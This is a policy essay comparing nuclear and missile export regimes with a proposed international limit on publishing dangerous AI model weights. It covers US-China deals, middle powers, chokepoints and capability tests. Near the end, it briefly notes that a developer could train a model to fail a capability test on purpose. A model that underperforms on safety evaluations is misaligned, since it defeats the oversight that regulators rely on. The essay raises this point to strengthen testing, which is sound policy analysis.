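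Pakistan benefited from the gap. The engineer A. Q. Khan had given it centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco, but it still needed parts from abroad, including inverters, which are common electrical devices. Some types can run centrifuges. Britain suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for them. There were no meetings where Britain could propose a common control, so it restricted its own exports and approached other governments one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

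Stewart thinks the group could have coordinated controls on such goods without agreeing on full-scope safeguards. That is plausible, since France did not object to every control. On this view, the group's weak guidelines did less harm than its decision to stop meeting when members could not agree on one rule.

### How the stricter rule passed

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme around the 1991 Gulf War revived the group. France decided that year to join the NPT, which removed its main reason for rejecting full-scope safeguards. By October, Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted a full-scope safeguards requirement as national policy, according to the British record summarised in *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Germany, with Australian support, proposed adding it to the group's guidelines.

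The members adopted the rule in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should not authorise listed exports to a state without nuclear weapons unless it has accepted safeguards on all its current and future peaceful nuclear activities. The rule allows exceptions for the safety of existing facilities and does not apply to existing contracts. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the group also agreed to control 67 categories of dual-use items, and in 1993 it wrote the full-scope rule into the guidelines. It could still agree only on "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing, and years later it granted India an exception.

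The 1975 compromise gave the suppliers a text and a membership to build on, but it did not guarantee the stricter rule. It took the shock of Iraq, the end of the Cold War and a reversal of French policy for the suppliers to adopt that rule, more than sixteen years after the first guidelines.

### Starting without the largest exporters

The United States negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) with a narrower group, the other G7 countries, and announced it on 16 April 1987. Bowen (1997) explains in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly the minimum payload and range needed to deliver a simple nuclear weapon in a region such as the Middle East. They would judge exports of dual-use components case by case.

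The G7 governments argued for about 18 months over whether to control rockets that launch satellites. Controls would hurt civilian space projects, but a satellite launcher and a long-range missile use nearly the same technology. Speier, who helped negotiate the missile regime, writes in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* that "all seven governments yielded to the laws of physics". The reluctant members therefore accepted a strict rule at the start, which France had not done in the nuclear talks.

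Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not always follow its rules. European companies supplied Argentina's Condor II rocket project, and the United States had to talk France out of selling rocket engine technology to India and Brazil. The regime had no inspectors or penalties of its own. In 1990 the US Congress required sanctions on companies that broke the regime's rules, with an exception for most exports that another member had approved.

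The founders had left out China and the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles. American officials said it was simpler to begin with close allies. Bowen thinks they more likely expected Moscow to refuse, because it earned money and influence from missile sales. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that the negotiators also gave up on stopping the Soviet Scud, which about a dozen countries already had, and wrote the rules to exclude it. The Scud-B has a range of 280 kilometres, just below the limit.

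Washington then dealt with the outsiders one by one. The table draws on the accounts by Bowen and Karp.

| Supplier | What the United States offered or threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Sanctions and the loss of American defence business | Agreed to follow the rules without joining |
| Russia | Access to the satellite launch market and the international space station | Scaled back a rocket deal with India; joined in 1995 and kept its long-range missiles |
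| Brazil | Help with its space programme | Gave up military missile projects; joined in 1995 and kept its satellite launcher |
| South Korea | Permission for short-range missiles and larger space rockets | Joined in 2001 |
| China | Lifting of sanctions | Promised in 1992 to follow the rules but kept helping Pakistan; the United States vetoed its membership in 2004 |

In 1993 members extended the regime to missiles intended for chemical or biological weapons, but the Clinton administration relaxed its conditions for new members the same year. Speier warns that wider membership weakens controls, because countries demand "peaceful" rocket technology in return for joining. Karp regards such deals as essential to expanding the regime. Brazil's case supports both views, since it ended its military projects but also gained access to technology that the founders had wanted to keep from it.

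The MTCR's effect is hard to separate from other changes. Karp writes that roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four were candidates 25 years after the regime began, but he partly credits the end of the Cold War. Sidhu is more sceptical in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, arguing that political change at home and better relations with neighbours mattered at least as much in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. Clingendael's *The MCTR at 30* (2017) points out that the regime also failed to stop missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. The evidence suggests that the controls delayed countries that depended on imports and gave some of them a reason to abandon their programmes.

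### The nuclear analogy for AI

The nuclear group admitted reluctant suppliers on weak terms and tightened the terms later. The missile regime followed this pattern only in part, because its founders began with a strict rule and softened the conditions for some later members. Reluctant governments changed their minds in both cases, and neither case shows that a group must wait for every important supplier to join.

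Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the nuclear model to AI chips rather than model weights. He proposes an international agency to set standards for frontier AI and monitor compliance, and an agreement to withhold the most advanced chips from countries that do not comply. He argues that chips are physical, costly and made by very few companies. Each dual-use item on the nuclear supplier group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The necessary companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so several middle powers would have influence over such an agreement.

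Belfield answers three objections to the analogy. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger. He replies that agreement is already considerable and that tests of new models will supply more evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. He concedes that this may be true of a trained model but not of the equipment and energy needed to train it. The third, which he attributes to Watson, is that the nuclear inspection agency has "already failed". He rejects this, citing the agency's record of setting standards and detecting violations.

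Belfield's reply about intangible software works for training but not for publication, because chip controls can't stop someone from releasing a model that is already trained. The controls also depend on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power, as Belfield acknowledges, and DeepSeek's V3 was competitive while staying well below the 10²⁶ threshold he discusses. Belfield also proposes that national regulators eventually decide, after independent tests, whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. That could cover publishing weights, but each government would have to enforce it at home.

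### Where weights differ

Nuclear and missile suppliers can ask a buyer to accept inspections, refuse one country and supply another, or cancel a contract halfway through. A developer that publishes weights supplies everyone at once and has no buyer to question. Export controls also usually exempt published information, and the American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. A supplier group for weights would therefore have to control the decision to publish.

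Nuclear suppliers could also still act after designs leaked. Pakistan had the Urenco designs but still had to buy parts, and Britain could detect and obstruct those purchases. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run them, which they can rent.

Gradual tightening is much riskier for model weights for the same reason. France's terms in 1975 protected contracts it had already signed, but other governments could still press it to abandon the Pakistani plant. If governments accepted a weak rule on weights and took sixteen years to strengthen it, every model published in the meantime would remain available. Speier observed that exporters hurry to complete sales while governments negotiate new controls. Developers could do the same with releases, and publishing a model could take only an afternoon.

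Model weights are easier to control than centrifuge parts in one respect, because a company that publishes a model usually announces it. Other governments would quickly know if the release broke a rule, whereas Pakistan's purchases looked like ordinary trade. Quick detection could support penalties that deter later releases.

The MTCR's founders accepted that they could not recall the Scud, which many countries already had, and focused on restricting more dangerous missiles. A limit on releasing weights could likewise cover only models more capable than those already published. It would have to rise whenever a developer outside the group published a stronger model. The MTCR's limits still restricted other buyers after China sold missiles to Pakistan, but a single Chinese release of a dangerous model would make it available to every country the group was trying to keep it from.

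## Whether a coalition to limit release could work without middle powers

A supplier group for weights would have to include China. The United States and China could achieve a lot on their own, because their companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The two governments could hold back dangerous weights until developers elsewhere caught up. The length of that delay would depend on the few middle powers that have capable developers. Other middle powers matter less for the delay than for enforcing a limit and getting people to accept it.

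### Refusing a text and defeating a limit

APEC adopts texts by consensus, so Peru can block one as easily as China can. But doing so only affects what APEC adopts. If Peru blocked a limit there and the United States and China then agreed on the same limit between themselves, American and Chinese companies would still have to stop publishing dangerous weights.

To defeat the limit in practice, a state needs a developer that can train a model above the limit and is free to publish it, a platform that keeps forbidden files online, or enough computing capacity for others to train or run such models there. It does not need to belong to any international forum. The United Arab Emirates is in neither the G7 nor APEC, but its Technology Innovation Institute publishes model weights. A capable enough model from the institute would defeat a limit that all 21 APEC members had signed.

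In the nuclear talks of 1975, France could both refuse the guidelines and sell the equipment anyway. Few governments are in that position with AI, because most of those that could refuse a summit declaration have no developer near the frontier.

### How far behind the outsiders are

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released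 five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than another model of about that age. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts open models about three months behind on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on outside data. Future gaps may differ from these estimates. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule.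 Later tests of Kimi K3 fit the earlier pattern, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for the best models from France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, India or Japan. They probably trail the Chinese open models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model at the time of their release, and neither came from a middle power. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant models developed in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. But the count is a poor measure of quality, and a single strong French model would be enough to defeat a limit. How many months these countries are behind China is the most important unknown in judging a two-country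 deal.

### How much time a US-China limit would buy

Start the clock when a dangerous capability first appears in any model, which has usually been a closed American one. Without a limit, an American or Chinese company publishes weights with that capability some months later. With a limit, nobody does so until a developer outside the deal catches up. The time gained is therefore:

delay = outsiders' lag − lag at which members would have published

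Suppose, for illustration, that members would have published after 6 months without the limit and that the fastest outsider needs 18. The limit then delays release by 12 months. If the capability is finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals have 18 months instead of 6 to fix the flaws before anyone can download the tool. Release of each later capability would also be delayed by 12 months as long as both lags stayed the same. If the outsiders' lag fell to 6 months or less, the limit would not delay release at all.

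The delay a coalition can achieve depends on the fastest outside developer willing to publish its model. If that developer is 18 months behind the coalition and the next is 24 months behind, persuading the first to join adds 6 months to the delay. A country without a developer does not lengthen the delay by joining.

An outsider can shorten the delay through distillation, using a member's closed model to train its own and skipping some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this on an "industrial scale" using fraudulent accounts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A laboratory in Paris or Seoul could use the same method. The table shows what happens in the example.

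| Illustrative case | Fastest outsider's lag | Lag at which members would have published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Copying saves the outsider 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Copying saves the outsider 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| No copying, and the fastest outsider joins | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

Copying a model through distillation may not transfer every ability equally well. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, distillation would weaken a limit on general capability faster than a limit on a specific cyber skill.

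A limit on release could also lengthen the outsiders' lag, because many national projects start from someone else's published weights and would lose their best future starting points. But training is getting more efficient, which could shorten the lag. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that better algorithms and model designs now produce gains that once needed more computing power. A model that only three companies can afford to train this year may be affordable to a dozen next year.

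If someone stole a member's closed weights and posted them, the delay created by outsiders' lag could end within a day. A release limit therefore also needs a provision for securing weights.

### What governments can still control after publication

Once weights are public, governments can still try to control where people get them, the machines that run them, and what else an attacker needs. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

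| Chokepoint | What a government can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Order them to remove the files | Saved copies and mirrors (duplicate sites) abroad |
| Rented computing | Make providers check customers and refuse to host certain models | Private machines, foreign providers, smaller models |
| Products built on the model | Ban them, or require tests first | Private and criminal use |
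| Physical materials | Control supplies for biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks, which need none |
| Likely targets | Fix software flaws and strengthen defences | Flaws that nobody has fixed in time |

Rented computing looks like the most promising of these for the very largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people who want to use the whole model have to rent machines from a company, which a government can regulate. But price will not stop many attackers. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models.

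Governments have so far concentrated on hosted services. The Atlantic Council reports that in 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app, Italy's regulator stopped the company from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. These measures addressed an app that sent users' data to China, but did not affect people who ran DeepSeek's weights locally, which does not involve sending data elsewhere.

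*Model Panic*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Once the weights are published, it mostly determines who can use the capability easily. That can still help, because some would-be attackers, such as a teenager acting alone, will give up when the first download link fails. It does little to stop a criminal group with a saved copy and a rented server. Where weapons need physical materials, controlling those materials may do more good than trying to recall the weights.

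### What middle powers could withhold or supply

Middle powers could do more before publication than after it, but their laws would have to cover developers that move there from abroad. If the United States and China both forbade a company to publish a model, it could send its team to Singapore or Dubai and publish from there. The two governments could threaten the company's staff and business at home, but a law in the host country would be much simpler.

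Hosting mirrors, or copies of a model's files, is the one way a small state could easily undermine the coalition. Storing the files takes a few hard drives and an internet connection, and a government can refuse to act against a local site without having an AI industry. The damage would be limited, however, because people could share saved copies even if governments cooperated to block downloads. That cooperation would mainly affect casual users.

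Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, with China and all other countries sharing the rest. A middle power that lost access to American capacity could not replace it, but a single training run needs only a small part of the world's total. Control over chips is more evenly spread, so Washington would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate if it wanted to slow those outside the coalition by limiting their chips.

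Middle powers could also provide testing. A limit based on dangerous capabilities requires someone to measure them, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an American verdict on a Chinese model, just as Washington is unlikely to accept a Chinese verdict. Britain's AISI has already tested models from both countries. Germany is setting up a similar institute, and joint statements with Britain and France suggest that it will join the international network of such bodies, according to LawAI, a research group on AI law. Beijing might regard British and German testers as friends of Washington and prefer Singapore's, but either arrangement would be easier to defend than having each government test its own companies' models.

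Legitimacy is harder to measure. A limit agreed by the two countries with the best models would invite the old French complaint about a "cartel", because those two countries would keep their strongest systems and decide what everyone else could download. Governments that shared this complaint would have little reason to report a local developer who was about to break the rule.

### Whether a deal between Washington and Beijing is enough

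The main argument for a two-country deal is that American and Chinese companies made 94 of the 96 significant models in the count that Hedlin cites for the four countries. Two parties can also agree faster than thirty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A release limit avoids that obstacle because it restricts only publication. Neither government would have to give up a weapon, since both could go on building closed models for their own use.

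A coalition to limit release would not address models that are never released. Anthropic argued in its statement on open weights that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. Officials may therefore see great value in an agreement on weights if they worry about criminals and terrorists, but little if they worry mainly about Chinese military power.

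Hedlin adds that a deal would be easier if the United States and China both published frontier models, because each would then give up something comparable. If American companies had no strong open models of their own, an American proposal to limit open weights would look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry. He wants Washington to spend tens of billions of dollars on such models. This would mean building up open models in order to have something to trade away, which is how arms negotiators have often reasoned.

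Experts disagree about verification. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that neither government could accept it politically, since outsiders would need access to confidential weights and training processes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A limit on release is easier to check than a limit on training, because outsiders can see when a model has been published. But to prevent a breach, inspectors have to see the model while it is still secret, so Leicht's objection still applies.

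A deal between two governments could therefore work for a while, if both wanted it. Their talks in late 2026 produced only unspecified "guardrails", but China has considered stronger measures at home. According to The Wire China, the country's commerce ministry discussed options with developers in July that went as far as barring the public release of their most advanced models.

### Which middle powers have to be inside

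Some middle powers must be inside the coalition. On the calculation above, the deal lasts longer if the fastest outside developers join, and these are probably in France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, India and Japan. Taiwan and the Netherlands matter for chips, and Britain for testing. Adding fifty more governments to these nine would make the limit look better, but any of them could refuse the text.

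Even a group of nine would cause problems. China would not accept Taiwan joining as a state, although both belong to APEC, which calls its members "economies" for this reason. India might ask for more than its developers' current abilities justify. A government could also join, use its membership to learn how close it was to the frontier, and then leave.

Some proposals would give middle powers a much larger role than signing an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* recommends a treaty with a computing threshold. Above that threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. British, Japanese or Korean testers would then share a power that the two leading governments now hold alone. The treaty covers development, but the same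 network could decide whether a finished model was safe to publish. The two governments would give up less this way than by handing over control of development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence to a defensive military alliance, citing former rivals who joined forces against an urgent common threat. A coalition to limit release still lacks that shared sense of threat. Washington, Beijing and the middle powers they needed would all have to fear dangerous weights more than they feared one another. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop, finds that the debate about AI sovereignty in many middle powers has not centred on cyberattacks, biological weapons or rogue agents. Dependence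 on foreigners seems a more urgent problem there. A serious attack on a hospital or power grid by someone using downloaded weights could quickly change those priorities.

### A coalition that middle powers start themselves

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers begin without the two leading countries. Because middle powers can neither win the AI race nor stop it alone, they would form a coalition to deter every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The paper calls their present course a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner of the race will respect its sovereignty.

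Such a coalition would not at first delay the publication of weights, because its members' developers are not the first to publish dangerous capabilities. In the example, the weights would still appear after 6 months, from California or Beijing. A coalition of democracies that included the United States but not China would have a similar weakness, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for proposing a coalition of this kind while invoking nuclear weapons, and argues that he neglects the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. Unlike the coalition he proposed, the first nuclear suppliers' meeting, in London, included the Soviet Union.

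Middle powers could still limit sales by companies that ignore them. The EU can already restrict a model's access to its market, and a larger group of countries could all require the same tests before a company sells products built on a model. Moonshot gives away weights but charges for its hosted service, so it could lose revenue in Europe and Japan. The September 2026 call for mandatory testing shows some support for this approach.

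Members of the coalition could leave under pressure. Washington could deal with them one at a time, threatening one government's chip supply and offering another a data centre. Leicht argues that no middle power wants to lose American goodwill, because it might also lose American computing power and models. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but a government that fears Washington would probably not accept them. Middle powers are more likely to succeed if they aim only to agree on tests and a draft limit, so that the text is ready if the two leading governments ever want one.

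### Whether a limit would backfire

Opponents of restriction often say that it drives other countries towards China. After the US government blocked access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, many foreign observers saw evidence of an American "kill switch", according to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Khawam explains that the government required a licence for any foreign person to use the models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to turn more towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

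CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had already warned that open models were a possible "escape hatch" from the American export rule of January 2025, because the rule exempted published weights and so gave countries with restricted access a reason to invest in them. An article in Lawfare (2026) links much of the interest in national AI projects to fear that Washington will change its rules or exploit other countries' dependence.

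All of this is good evidence against restrictions that the United States imposes alone, but weaker evidence against a joint limit. If China also stopped publishing dangerous weights, users would have no new Chinese models above the limit to turn to, though they would keep the older ones, which nobody can take back. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in October 2026, Vivek Chilukuri described Beijing's draft export controls as a sign of a potential shift away from its long support for open weights. If a ministry in Jakarta chose Chinese weights to escape American control, its supply of new ones could come to depend on a licence from Beijing.

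A joint limit would still deepen dependence in another way. Countries that wanted the strongest capabilities would have to rent them from American or Chinese companies, on terms those companies' governments could change. Some would respond by spending more on their own developers, and if those developers caught up in 12 months instead of 18, the illustrative delay would shrink by half. Supporters of a limit therefore have to count the months of delay lost to this backlash, as well as to copying, though the backlash does not show that a limit is pointless.

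### Terms that might bring middle powers in

Washington could offer assured access to its strongest models to governments that promise not to publish weights above the limit. Even a government satisfied with cheap open models for schools and tax offices may want the best system for cyber defence. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses a similar exchange of frontier access for safety and security commitments, and finds three obstacles. Many governments do not trust American promises. The bargain also seems most workable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and many countries have nothing comparable. Finally, safety commitments framed around catastrophe do not appeal to governments with more immediate worries, such as lost jobs.

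Since June 2026, trust has been the hardest obstacle. A more credible offer might let a partner run the restricted model in a secure data centre on its own territory, so that Washington could not switch it off with a letter, but this would create more copies that could be stolen. Access from both American and Chinese suppliers would also help protect a partner against being cut off. It would fit what Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) calls "managed interdependence", in which countries accept that they need others and spread the risk among several partners.

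Assured access also makes copying easier. If French developers can query a restricted model every day, they may learn enough from it to shorten their lag from 18 months to 12. This does no harm while France keeps its promise not to publish above the limit, but if France leaves, the coalition faces a more capable outsider than it would have without the deal. The access agreement should therefore forbid training on the model's answers and end if the partner leaves, though the partner would still keep whatever it had learned. Access deals may also encourage governments to subsidise open-weight developers, because a country with a strong developer can get more in return for restraining it, much as some countries obtained help with rockets by joining the missile regime.

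The United States could make such an offer through two existing initiatives. One is Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership under which 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI by late June 2026, according to Axios. The other is an export programme that helps American companies sell packages of AI technology abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on satisfying foreign demands for control. Both initiatives are meant to sell American AI, and neither has a known condition on publishing weights, but Washington could add one to future packages.

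A high threshold for restrictions would probably persuade more governments than an offer of access, because they would give up less. Most of what middle powers want from open weights (translation, medical records, public services) does not require a model that can plan an attack. *Responsibility follows control* reports that Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supports mandatory tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The paper is firmly in favour of open weights and argues that the real dispute is about when the risks justify restricting a release.

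Such a threshold could be based on AISI's simulated attack, with members agreeing to withhold any model that could complete all 32 steps without human help. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps and V4-Pro did worse, so both could have been published under that rule, as could the smaller models that most national projects use. The test would need safeguards, because AISI's networks have no active defenders, the testers did not try everything that might improve the open models' scores, and a developer could train a model to fail on purpose. Governments would also need a separate test for biological weapons, since a model that is poor at hacking can still be good at chemistry.

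The Wire China warns that an open model that passes a badly drawn test will spread everywhere, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake. A coalition runs this risk if it sets the line too high, and it loses the middle powers' support if it sets the line too low. It could reduce the first risk by setting the line somewhat below the capability it fears, and the second by reviewing the line every few months as defences improve.

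The coalition could also promise to release withheld weights later. Withholding a hacking model gives people time to fix the software flaws it can find, and once they have fixed them, there is less reason to keep the model private. Middle powers would then be agreeing to wait a year for certain models instead of giving them up. The promise would be worth much less for models that help make biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people from a virus. Members would have to tell their partners at the start that some weights might never be released.
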